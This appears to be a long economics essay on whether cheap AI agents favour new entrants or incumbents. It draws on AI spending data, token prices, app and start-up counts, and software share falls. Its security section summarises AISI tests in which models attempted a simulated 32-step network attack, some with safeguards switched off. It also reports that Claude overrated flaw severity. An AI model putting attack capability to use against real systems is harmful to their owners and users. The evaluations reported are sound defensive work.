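Most companies still use agents under human supervision. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) examines when customers of Ramp, an American payments company, use tokens. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14 percent of the week's use. Its share was 9.8 percent in late 2025 and 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Stevens concludes that employees start and supervise most AI use during working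 hours. Sunday's share may have fallen because agents work alone less than before, or because more office workers use AI on weekdays. If people have to be present, a company can't increase its useful token spending much faster than it can find people to direct the agents.

### What companies spend on AI

Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that the top 1 percent of businesses spend $7,449 a month on AI per employee, while the median business spends $11.38. Its data cover more than 70,000 American businesses of many kinds. Tunguz multiplies the monthly figures by twelve, to get $89,000 and $137 a year, but incorrectly describes them as spending per engineer at software companies.

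The difference matters most at the median company, where few employees write code. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. If that share holds at every company, and engineers are a tenth of the staff at the median company and half the staff at the top ones, Ramp's figures imply about $980 a year per engineer at the median and $129,000 at the top. The gap shrinks from about 650-fold per employee to 130-fold per engineer.

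Spending has risen since Tunguz wrote. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, gives the figures for October:

| AI spending per employee per month | Ramp's June report | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of companies | $7,449 | $10,200 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 |
| Median company | $11.38 | $16.32 |

Ramp sells company cards and software for controlling costs, including AI costs, so it gains when companies worry about their AI bills. Its customers are also unusually keen on technology. Сизов (2026) notes in *Витрати на штучний інтелект на одного працівника в провідних компаніях США впали* that 56 percent of them paid for AI in August, while only 22 percent of businesses in a Census Bureau survey reported using it. Ramp's median, at least, is similar to the result of an independent survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026). More than half of the firms in that survey expected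 to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, and Ramp's October median comes to $196 a year. The top tenth in the Atlanta survey planned to spend at least $2,800.

Ramp's totals cover more than engineering. According to TechInformed, they include chatbot subscriptions, tokens that companies buy for their own programs and rented AI chips. A start-up that sells an AI service may therefore report the cost of serving customers as well as building its product.

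Kharazian describes the top 1 percent of spenders per employee as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, which mostly excludes the established giants. That fits Casado's prediction of well-funded newcomers better than the idea that incumbents outspend everyone. But spending per employee can mislead, because a product's quality depends on total spending. A start-up with 20 people at the rate for the top 1 percent spends about $204,000 a month, while an incumbent with 10,000 people at the rate for the top 10 percent spends $8 million.

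### Falling prices and catch-up cost

An incumbent's larger compute budget protects it only while the same work stays expensive. The average price that Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in August, and by a further 21 percent over the month before Kharazian's November report. Part of this fall came from customers choosing cheaper models, so these figures overstate how much the price of any particular capability fell.

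Price estimates for a fixed level of ability go back further. Tunguz writes that token prices have fallen tenfold every year for three years, but in the footnote's example, the price of models in the same class as OpenAI's GPT-4 fell from $30 to under $3 per million tokens over the whole three years. That price slightly more than halved each year, and the OECD's price index fell at about the same rate between 2024 and 2026. Huxiu's *Ramp AI Index显示最积极采用AI的公司每月每位员工花费7500美元* (2026) reports a steeper fall of 98 percent in the cost of GPT-4-level performance since late 2022, although GPT-4 only went on sale in March 2023.

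A finished program does not always get cheaper at the same rate, because newer models may use more tokens. On the MirrorCode tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

Suppose all the same that the cost of a given piece of agents' work halves every year, and that an incumbent spends $10 million a year on it. An entrant could reproduce last year's work for $5 million, the previous year's for $2.5 million, and so on. After five years the incumbent has spent $50 million, and the entrant can match it for $9.7 million. However long the incumbent continues, the entrant's bill never exceeds $10 million. In general, if a fraction r of the cost remains after a year, the catch-up cost approaches

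annual spending × r / (1 − r)

With costs falling by 20 percent a year instead of 50, r is 0.8 and the limit is four years' spending.

That covers only the agents' work. If the incumbent also spent $10 million a year on people to decide what to build and check the results, and the entrant had to repeat all of their work, catching up after five years would cost about $60 million. The entrant can avoid some of this cost because it can see which features the incumbent kept and skip the experiments that failed. In MirrorCode, the existing program serves as the specification.

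Better models save people's time too. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote Carlini's compiler, or to the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. Carlini saw a similar jump between versions. The model before Opus 4.6 could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large project. An entrant that waits for a better model may get improvements that the incumbent could not have bought earlier at any price.

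An incumbent can keep raising the cost of catching up by spending more each year. If its $10 million token budget doubles annually, it reaches $160 million in the fifth year. Matching all five years of work then costs an entrant about $107 million, roughly a third of the $310 million the incumbent spent. Three-quarters of the entrant's cost comes from reproducing the incumbent's latest year of work. If customers hardly notice what that year added, the entrant can skip most of it.

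## Finding security flaws: results that improve with spending

Nearly doubling the token budget barely improved coding agents' results on SWE-Bench Pro. Agents that test the security of computer systems gain much more from extra tokens. Of all the work agents do, security testing best fits the first of the five conditions, because results keep improving as spending rises. An agent can usually check for itself whether a suspected flaw is real, and a wrong guess wastes only tokens.

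### A 32-step test

In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just announced but would not release to the public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that takes a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and finishing 22 steps on average. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit.

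AISI had already tested seven earlier models with different token budgets in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Using ten times as many tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59 percent. If a product's quality rose with spending at that rate, John Sutton's β would be about 5, compared with roughly 150 on SWE-Bench Pro. The market would then have room for about four firms.

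Each extra dollar still buys less than the one before. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that every doubling of the budget raises the success rate by about the same amount. Going from 50 to 100 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 10 to 20 million, but costs five times as much. As the budget grows, the cost per success falls at first, then rises because agents spend the extra tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. Very small budgets achieve little on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the 32 steps with fewer than 30 million tokens.

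The exercise was easier than a real attack because the agent started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* put the cost of each attempt at $12,500, which is almost certainly too high. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026) explains that the estimate charges all 100 million tokens at $125 per million, the price for text that the model writes. Agents mostly reread text, which costs far less. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* later priced a run of the same length on Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. Mythos Preview's list price was five times that of Opus 4.6, which suggests about $425 per attempt, or $1,400 per success, an amount a small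 start-up could afford.

### Whether defenders have to outspend attackers

Breunig, a technology writer, concludes from AISI's results that, in general, a defender must spend more tokens on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. Breunig compares this to "proof of work", the system by which Bitcoin rewards computers for sheer amounts of calculation. Breunig expects software development to gain a third stage, after writing the code and reviewing it, in which agents look for flaws until the budget runs out. Only money limits this stage, whereas writing the code is limited by people's time. If Breunig is right, the richest firms should have the safest products.

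AISI's exercise is weak support for this rule. Its designers had built a route through the network, so it measured how far an agent could get along that route, not whether agents keep finding new flaws in the same program. A program has a finite number of flaws. Suppose it has 20, each search has a 50 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, and the owner fixes every flaw found. After five searches, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one flaw is left, and an attacker needs only one. After ten searches the chance is 2 percent, and an attacker cannot raise it even by spending a hundred times as much as the owner.

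Breunig's rule works better if some flaws are far harder to find than others, so that each doubling of spending on the search uncovers a few more. An attacker who spends twice as much as the owner will then find some flaws that the owner missed.

There is evidence for both possibilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that people and other AI tools had already examined closely. But Mozilla found 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The Firefox results come from *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May progress report on its early-access programme for selected organisations. A better model may therefore find flaws that a thorough search with an earlier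 model missed. New features also bring new flaws, so the software's owner has to keep searching.

Breunig argues that the value of a successful attack determines how much attackers will spend, and therefore how much defenders must spend. Even if this is right, a large budget may protect an incumbent less than it seems to. A bank with 10 million customers is a more valuable target than one with 10,000, so it has to spend more, and the cost per customer may be about the same for both.

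If flaws do run out, the cost depends on the program rather than the number of customers. Suppose it takes $200,000 to find and fix nearly all the flaws in a banking program. That comes to two cents per customer for the large bank and $20 for the small one. Large firms then have an advantage, although an old firm usually has more code to search. They may still find it hard to charge for the extra safety, because customers can rarely tell how many flaws a product has left.

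Small firms can avoid much of this cost by building on open-source code, which anyone may read, use and change. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) argues that open-source libraries (ready-made components shared by many programs) become more valuable because one search for flaws benefits all their users. If 1,000 companies split the cost of a $200,000 search, each pays $200. This is a reason not to follow some programmers' recommendation to use coding agents to write private replacements for such libraries.

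Pooling has two weaknesses. Breunig points out that a widely used library is also a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on it. And every company that uses the library would prefer the others to pay.

### Who got Mythos Preview first

Easy entry usually requires that newcomers can rent the same tools as established firms. At first, the market did not meet this condition, because most firms could not buy Mythos Preview at any price. In April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that selected organisations would use the model to fix their software before attackers had something similar. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, or about $2 million each if divided equally among the first 50 or so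 organisations.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partner organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way makes sense for preventing harm, but few start-ups have software that so many people depend on. The first group included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. They had early use of a tool that many of their smaller competitors lacked.

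Help for smaller projects went mainly to open-source code. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists donations of $2.5 million to two open-source security organisations, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. People who maintain open-source projects could also apply for access to the model through a scheme Anthropic had started in February. Willison's *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (2026) describes the scheme's original offer of six free months of a $200-a-month subscription. Projects qualified automatically with 5,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub or a million monthly downloads from npm, a library of JavaScript components. Anthropic could also accept smaller projects that many others relied on. A start-up with private code would have benefited mostly through the libraries it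 used.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic gave the public less help with security work than it gave selected defenders. It blocked Fable 5 from security tasks and passed those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8 (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*). Selected defenders received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some restrictions removed (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*). Both models cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to security professionals who could show they qualified.

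### What early access was worth

Within about six weeks, Anthropic and its first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious. It is hard to know how many of these they would have found without Mythos Preview, because the free usage also let them search much more than before. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, but considers its advantage in finding new ones unclear. The model's clearest benefits were fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws mattered, both of which save experts' time.

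Firms outside the programme could also have found some of the same flaws with other models. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that small, publicly available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He also objects that Anthropic withheld the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Anthropic's usual policy is to withhold details until software owners have had time to fix the flaws.

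Other models soon finished AISI's exercise. The table shows results with 100 million tokens per attempt. They come from the April report, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by AISI and CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model.

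| Reported in 2026 | Model | Availability | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Selected organisations | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Public | 3 of 10 |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | None |
| July | Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 1 of 10 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the April result within about a month. By July, four publicly released closed models (which customers can use but not download) had completed the exercise, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts. But the testers had switched off these models' safeguards, so ordinary customers may not get the same results.

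The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 finished the exercise once and completed 17 steps on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, available since the end of August, came closer on a test of how well models exploit known flaws. Crosley cites results from Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

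AISI estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in security work, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. An attempt at the exercise using 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither model finished it.

An organisation that received Mythos Preview in April therefore had an advantage of roughly one to five months, depending on which models its competitors could use and what they could use them for. The flaws it fixed in that time stay fixed, but competitors can now look for flaws in their own products with models that are about as good, usually at a lower price per token.

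### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Breunig's rule counts the tokens each side spends on searching, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source projects, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for May.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
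|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers fixed about three flaws a day over this period. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived. Anthropic may have missed some fixes, because maintainers do not always announce them.

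Many more suspected flaws have not reached the maintainers. By November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966, but the outside security firms that check these findings had reviewed only 6,376. Those firms judged 94 percent of the reviewed flaws to be real. Anthropic says this human review is the limit on how many flaws it can report. Some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly because they need time to design the fixes.

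Reports can also waste maintainers' time. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent of the same flaws that severely. In 18 cases, maintainers had already fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity also found that Anthropic's detailed list showed 202 fixes when its summary listed 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws, including which ones to fix first.

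Companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers fix shared code. In May Anthropic reported that business customers had used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These customers did not have to report the flaws to outsiders and wait for a reply. Spending does help here, but it has to cover engineers as well as tokens.

AISI's search for security weaknesses in its own research platform showed how much engineers' time matters. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the two-week project used less than £1,000 of tokens, and that one model found a serious weakness for under £150. At the salary cost Tunguz assumes, one engineer would cost about $8,600 for those two weeks. Asking an agent to read the source code was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time. Many of the agent's reports were exaggerated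 or irrelevant, and AISI's most experienced engineers had to pick out the important ones.

An incumbent can hire more engineers than a start-up can, but Brooks's law limits how quickly the new hires can help. A start-up has less code to check, and the people who wrote it, or directed the agents that did, usually still work there.

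## New apps and solo founders since coding agents

In the first half of 2026, twice as many new apps appeared in Apple's App Store as a year earlier, probably because coding agents had made apps much cheaper to build. Most of the new apps have found few users, so the increase alone does not show that established firms are losing their protection.

### New apps and their users

The table shows worldwide counts of apps that appeared in the App Store, compiled by the research firm Sensor Tower and reported by The Information and TechSpot (2026). Some reports call these apps "submissions", a term that would also cover apps that Apple rejected.

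| Period | New apps | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (record) | 890,000 | |
| 2022 (low point) | about 420,000 | |
| 2025 | nearly 600,000 | +30% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 235,800 | +84% |
| First half of 2026 | almost 560,000 | about +100% |

These figures imply about 324,000 new apps in the second quarter of 2026, so growth was still speeding up. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) reports 557,000 new apps for 2025, up 24 percent, and a 2016 peak of 1 million. The two firms' totals differ, but both show a sharp rise in new apps in 2025, the year coding agents came into wide use.

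App Store downloads grew by only 3 percent in 2025 and 2 percent in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew a little faster, by about 5 percent in the second quarter. *App Store-Umsätze* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's worldwide figures for that quarter. Apps other than games earned $24.4 billion, up 14.6 percent, while mobile games earned $19.2 billion, down 4.5 percent. Generative AI apps contributed most to the overall growth, and the best-known of these come from heavily funded AI developers.

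New apps could have taken users from older ones without raising total downloads. To check this, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed each month's new apps for three months after release. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before coding agents to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025. Downloads of new Android apps were also level, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell.

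During 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent, so the share with at least ten fell by a third, from about 21 to 14 percent. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* reports that 60 percent more iPhone apps came out in December 2025 than in December 2024. Combining the two sources gives a rough estimate that the number of new apps reaching ten ratings grew by only 7 percent.

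### Why much more code led to few more releases

Demirer and colleagues also studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, saved 180 percent more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases.

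The study explains the difference with a model in which code passes through several stages before release, and people have to do some of the work at each stage. Suppose one stage produces G times as much as before, while people put no more time into the next. With the values that best fit the data on autocomplete, output at the next stage is multiplied by

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Even if G is infinite, this comes to only 1.59. There are five steps between lines of code and releases. Autocomplete users wrote 228 percent more code, which the formula converts to 9.1 percent more releases, close to the 10 percent the study measured. With infinite code, the formula gives 9.5 percent more releases.

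Agents did better than autocomplete because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. But the model suggests that neither a rich firm nor a newcomer gains much by buying more code if it has nobody to check and release it.

### Solo founders on Product Hunt

Product Hunt is a website where people launch digital products and other users vote on them. Each launch lists the product's makers, so researchers can tell solo founders from teams. In *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, Kim, Kang and Song (2026) analysed monthly data on 160,143 launches from April 2020 to July 2025.

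Launches rose from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, and by 2025 were nearly twice the 2022 level. Kim and colleagues compared the growth of solo launches with that of team launches to separate the effect on solo founders from a general boom. Teams could use ChatGPT too, so the comparison measures only how much more strongly solo founders responded than teams did.

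Relative to team launches, solo launches were about 10 percent above their 2022 level in 2023, 23 percent above it in 2024 and 86 percent above it in 2025. Kim and colleagues treat ChatGPT's release as the cause, but most of the increase came in 2025, which fits the arrival of coding agents better. The evidence is weaker because solo and team launches also diverged in 2021, before either technology was available, which Kim and colleagues attribute to three unusual months.

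Solo founders gained most in categories where teams had been common, such as financial technology and business software sold by subscription. Their products also became more distinctive, meaning that fewer other products launched on the same day had the same combination of labels.

The share of solo products with no update on Product Hunt within 12 months rose from 95.1 to 97 percent, more than twice the increase among teams. These products did not necessarily fail, since a founder can keep improving a product without announcing it there. But Kim and colleagues conclude that many solo founders were trying out an idea without committing to it.

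Teams' share of each day's ten highest-ranked products rose from 50 to 53 percent after ChatGPT's release, and the gains went mainly to teams of four or more. Solo founders had 3,171 products in the top ten in the 32 months before the release and 3,036 in the 32 months after it, although they launched many more products in the later period. Teams' share of all launches fell, but the study's figures for the fall are inconsistent. The text reports a fall of two percentage points, while a table in the appendix shows a fall from 34.2 to 19.1 percent.

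Kim and colleagues think teams stay ahead because co-founders combine different kinds of experience that are hard to write down, whereas AI models tend to give everyone similar answers. Teams may also rank higher because the ranking depends on votes and comments soon after launch, and five founders can ask more friends and colleagues to vote than one can. Or good ideas may attract co-founders.

This suggests that a solo founder with an AI subscription cannot yet fully replace a team. It does not show that established firms have an advantage, because a team on Product Hunt may be a new company.

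### New companies in China

In the largest study of AI and entry, *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) used China's official register to examine 12.8 million companies of all kinds founded between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into 166,156 hexagons of about 5 square kilometres and marked the 10,183 where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. People in those places should have found it easier to put generative AI to use.

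Cai and colleagues then compared marked and unmarked hexagons within the same city before and after ChatGPT's release. A change in a city's economy or policies would affect both kinds, so it should not distort the comparison. After the release, each marked hexagon gained about five more new companies per quarter than the others. That adds up to roughly 51,000 companies a quarter, or 6.0 percent of all new companies in China.

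All of the increase came from small companies, which the study defines as those with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000), while fewer large companies entered. The effect was strongest in fields such as retail, business services and online platforms, and among founders who had not recently started another company. New companies also had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams. The effect largely disappeared when Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison using patents unrelated to AI, so it probably wasn't just a result of inventive neighbourhoods doing well.

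The 6 percent figure depends on the assumption that ChatGPT had no effect on the unmarked hexagons. The true effect is larger if AI also encouraged founders there, and smaller if some founders simply registered in a technology district instead of a few streets away.

A Chinese law may also have contributed to the shift towards small companies. Since July 2024, it has required the owners of most new companies to pay in their registered capital within five years, which gives founders a reason to declare less. The comparison within cities removes this effect only if the law influenced founders equally in both kinds of hexagon.

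Cai and colleagues conclude that generative AI is "a pro-competitive force" that reduces concentration. But their evidence is about entry and doesn't include the new companies' sales or incumbents' market shares. Their data end before coding agents were widely used, so they mostly reflect AI's help with writing, planning and simpler programming.

### Business applications in the United States

American figures show a much smaller change. In October 2026, people filed 501,609 business applications, according to *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups* (Nordqvist, 2026). An application is a request for a tax number and does not mean that a business has started trading. The Census Bureau expects only 27,867 of October's applicants, about one in 18, to start paying employees within a year.

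New business applications began rising before generative AI was widely available. Finney, in *The floor moved*, gives a monthly average of 425,000 for 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year. The average for 2025 was 468,000. Poleg, in *New business applications, monthly*, shows that applications have stayed well above their pre-2020 level. Some commentators credit AI for the rise, including Duprey (2026), who suggests it as an explanation in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* while noting that almost none of the founders plan to hire.

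Business applications also grew little in the year when new apps doubled. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2025) imply about 500,000 applications in October 2025, almost the same number as a year later. The number of businesses expected to become employers fell by about 6 percent over that year, although the Bureau has since revised its figures.

The total can also rise when people lose their jobs and start freelancing, since they may file the same form as the founder of a software company. The count of employers leaves out founders who use agents instead of hiring anyone, so AI could be creating many one-person businesses without raising that count.

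### Many entrants can leave concentration unchanged

How much new entrants increase competition depends on how many sales they win. Suppose the four largest firms in a market have 40, 20, 10 and 10 percent of sales, and twenty small firms have 1 percent each. The concentration index is 0.222. If newcomers together take 1 percent of sales, drawn from every firm in proportion to its size, the index falls to 0.218, whether there are 1,000 newcomers or 10,000.

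A single successful entrant matters far more. If one entrant takes 20 percent of sales, again in proportion from every firm, the index falls to 0.182. If the entrant instead takes the leader's entire 40 percent, the index stays at 0.222, but the market has a new leader. The number of entrants is therefore a poor guide to both concentration and persistence.

App Store data fit the first case better. Many more apps are being released, but each month's new apps together attract no more early use than before, so they probably take no larger share from established apps. Incumbents might still cut prices or improve their products because they fear new competitors, and counts of apps and downloads would not show this.

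### Attention becomes the scarce input

People have limited time for apps. When agents make an app cheap to build, attracting users becomes a larger part of the cost of entry. Suppose an app costs $100,000 to build and its owner needs 50,000 users, who each cost $4 in advertising to attract. Entry then costs $300,000. If agents cut the building cost to $10,000, the total falls by 30 percent to $210,000. But if more developers enter and bid the price of advertising up to $6 per user, the total is $310,000, which is more than the original $300,000.

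An incumbent can often win this contest. It can promote a new product to its existing customers for free, and if it earns more from each customer than a newcomer does, it can pay more for advertising. App store search also tends to favour apps that already have many downloads and good ratings, which a new app cannot get until people find it. In John Sutton's theory, firms can compete on advertising as well as research, so if engineering becomes cheaper, they may just try to outspend each other on marketing instead.

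The store's owner also decides which apps customers can see. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* reports that Apple objects to how some AI-built apps are made and how they behave, and that it has begun using AI to help review the large number of apps. According to TechSpot, developers have complained of longer waits for approval, while Apple says it approves 90 percent of apps within 48 hours. TechSpot also reports complaints about apps that copy established ones. Stricter review would protect customers from bad copies, but a delay or rejection hurts a founder with one app more than a company with many.

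Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether new apps lack users because the apps are poor or because people don't find them. The distinction affects how long incumbents' advantage might last, because better models could improve poor apps but would not give people more time to look at new ones.

MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) suggests that quality is not the problem. The app-review site has received far more pitches since late 2025, many from first-time developers, without a marked fall in quality. But developers who pitch to a reviewer are probably more serious than most, so the typical new app may be worse.

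New apps may also need more time to attract users. Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data on coding agents, and a successful app can go through several versions before many people use it. Cheap experiments can be worthwhile even when most fail, as they were for some start-ups after Amazon began renting out servers.

Computer games show that small producers can gain market share as a group while most of them earn little. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) reports that on Steam, the largest store for PC games, independent studios' share of revenue from full games doubled between 2018 and 2024, to 48 percent. Yet of more than 20,000 games released in 2025, only about 300 earned over $1 million. The gain in revenue share came before coding agents, after free development tools and open online stores had made it cheap to enter the market.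 Madanamootoo and Alla warn that the typical developer may end up worse off, even though Madanamootoo co-founded a company that sells AI planning tools to game developers.

AI-assisted newcomers have already taken sales from established producers in some markets. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Goldberg and Lam on an online marketplace for stock images, where AI-generated pictures greatly increased supply and crowded out existing sellers. Newcomers may have done better there than in apps because buyers can judge a picture in seconds but need longer to learn whether an app is reliable.

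Software that customers build for themselves does not have to compete for attention. A company that needs a tool to merge documents does not have to find one in a store if an agent can write it. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) point out in *The Customer Is the Builder* that such a tool needs only the functions that one customer uses. Building it must still cost less than buying one, after including the costs of checking, hosting, maintenance and failures.

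Malo and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against at least one software purchase because it could build the software itself with coding agents. The survey did not measure how much spending this replaced or whether the home-made tools worked well. Purchased software's share of American investment kept growing, so any losses to home-made tools have been too small or too recent to reverse that trend.

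## Established business software companies in 2026

Customers who build their own tools have not visibly cut into sales of purchased software, but in 2026 many investors sold shares in business software companies as though they soon would. Most of these companies sell software as a service (SaaS), meaning customers pay a subscription and the program runs in the vendor's data centre. If cheap coding weakens established firms anywhere, it should do so here, because code is the most obvious thing these companies sell.

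### How far the shares fell

The first wave of selling in software shares came around the start of February, soon after Anthropic released extensions that let its office agent do work such as legal review and sales. Journalists called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse". Sonnenfeld, Tian and Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, put the total loss in the value of software companies at about $2 trillion.

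Share prices fell by different amounts at Salesforce, which sells the leading program for keeping track of customers; ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments; and Adobe, which makes Photoshop and other design programs. The table shows how far each company's shares had fallen since the start of the year. Its sources are Sonnenfeld and colleagues for the August figure; Sirois's *AI Cannibalization Is Hitting Salesforce and Adobe In Very Different Ways* (2026); AiSeek's *ServiceNow shares fell 26.95% after Q3 report* (2026); and AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026). The October figures for ServiceNow are calculated from its closing prices.

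| Date in 2026 | Company | Fall since January |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | Salesforce | about 20% |
| Mid-October | Salesforce | 11% |
| Mid-October | Adobe | 32% |
| October 28 | ServiceNow | 2% |
| October 29 | ServiceNow | 28% |
| November 20 | ServiceNow | 43% |

Nearly all of the year's fall in ServiceNow's share price came in the three weeks after it published its third-quarter results. The shares fell 27 percent on the first day. In early trading that day, Salesforce fell 6 percent and Workday, which sells personnel software, fell 5 percent, according to Moadel (2026), in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*. On November 17 Salesforce fell another 9.45 percent to close at $194.52, although it had published no new figures. It fell again after its results on December 2. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines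 a stellar quarter*, attributes that fall to a weak sales forecast.

### What investors were afraid of

People often discuss these falls as if they had one cause, but investors had several fears, and each would affect a vendor differently.

| Fear | What would happen to the vendor |
|---|---|
| Rivals copy the program cheaply | Customers demand lower prices when they renew |
| Customers build their own tools | They cancel subscriptions, probably for small products first |
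| Agents replace office workers | The same customers pay for fewer users |
| AI developers sell competing products | Customers spend their new money elsewhere |
| Investors leave technology shares in general | The share price falls but sales do not |

林 (2026), in *市場憂慮 AI 代理人衝擊軟體業 Salesforce 股價挫跌或遭低估 16%*, attributes November's selling mainly to the loss of office workers. Many vendors charge per employee, so if AI agents let a customer cut its service staff from 1,000 to 700, the vendor loses 30 percent of that customer's payments unless it raises the price per person by 43 percent. Such cuts are plausible. The accounting software company Xero uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions, and Sirois reports that 62 percent of those questions never reach a person.

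Salesforce is trying to charge more for each remaining user. Customers who want to use Anthropic's Claude with their Salesforce data must move to editions that cost 60 to 80 percent more. A customer that upgrades could cut its number of users by 38 to 44 percent before Salesforce earned less from it. So far, only 5 percent of sales and service workers have the more expensive editions.

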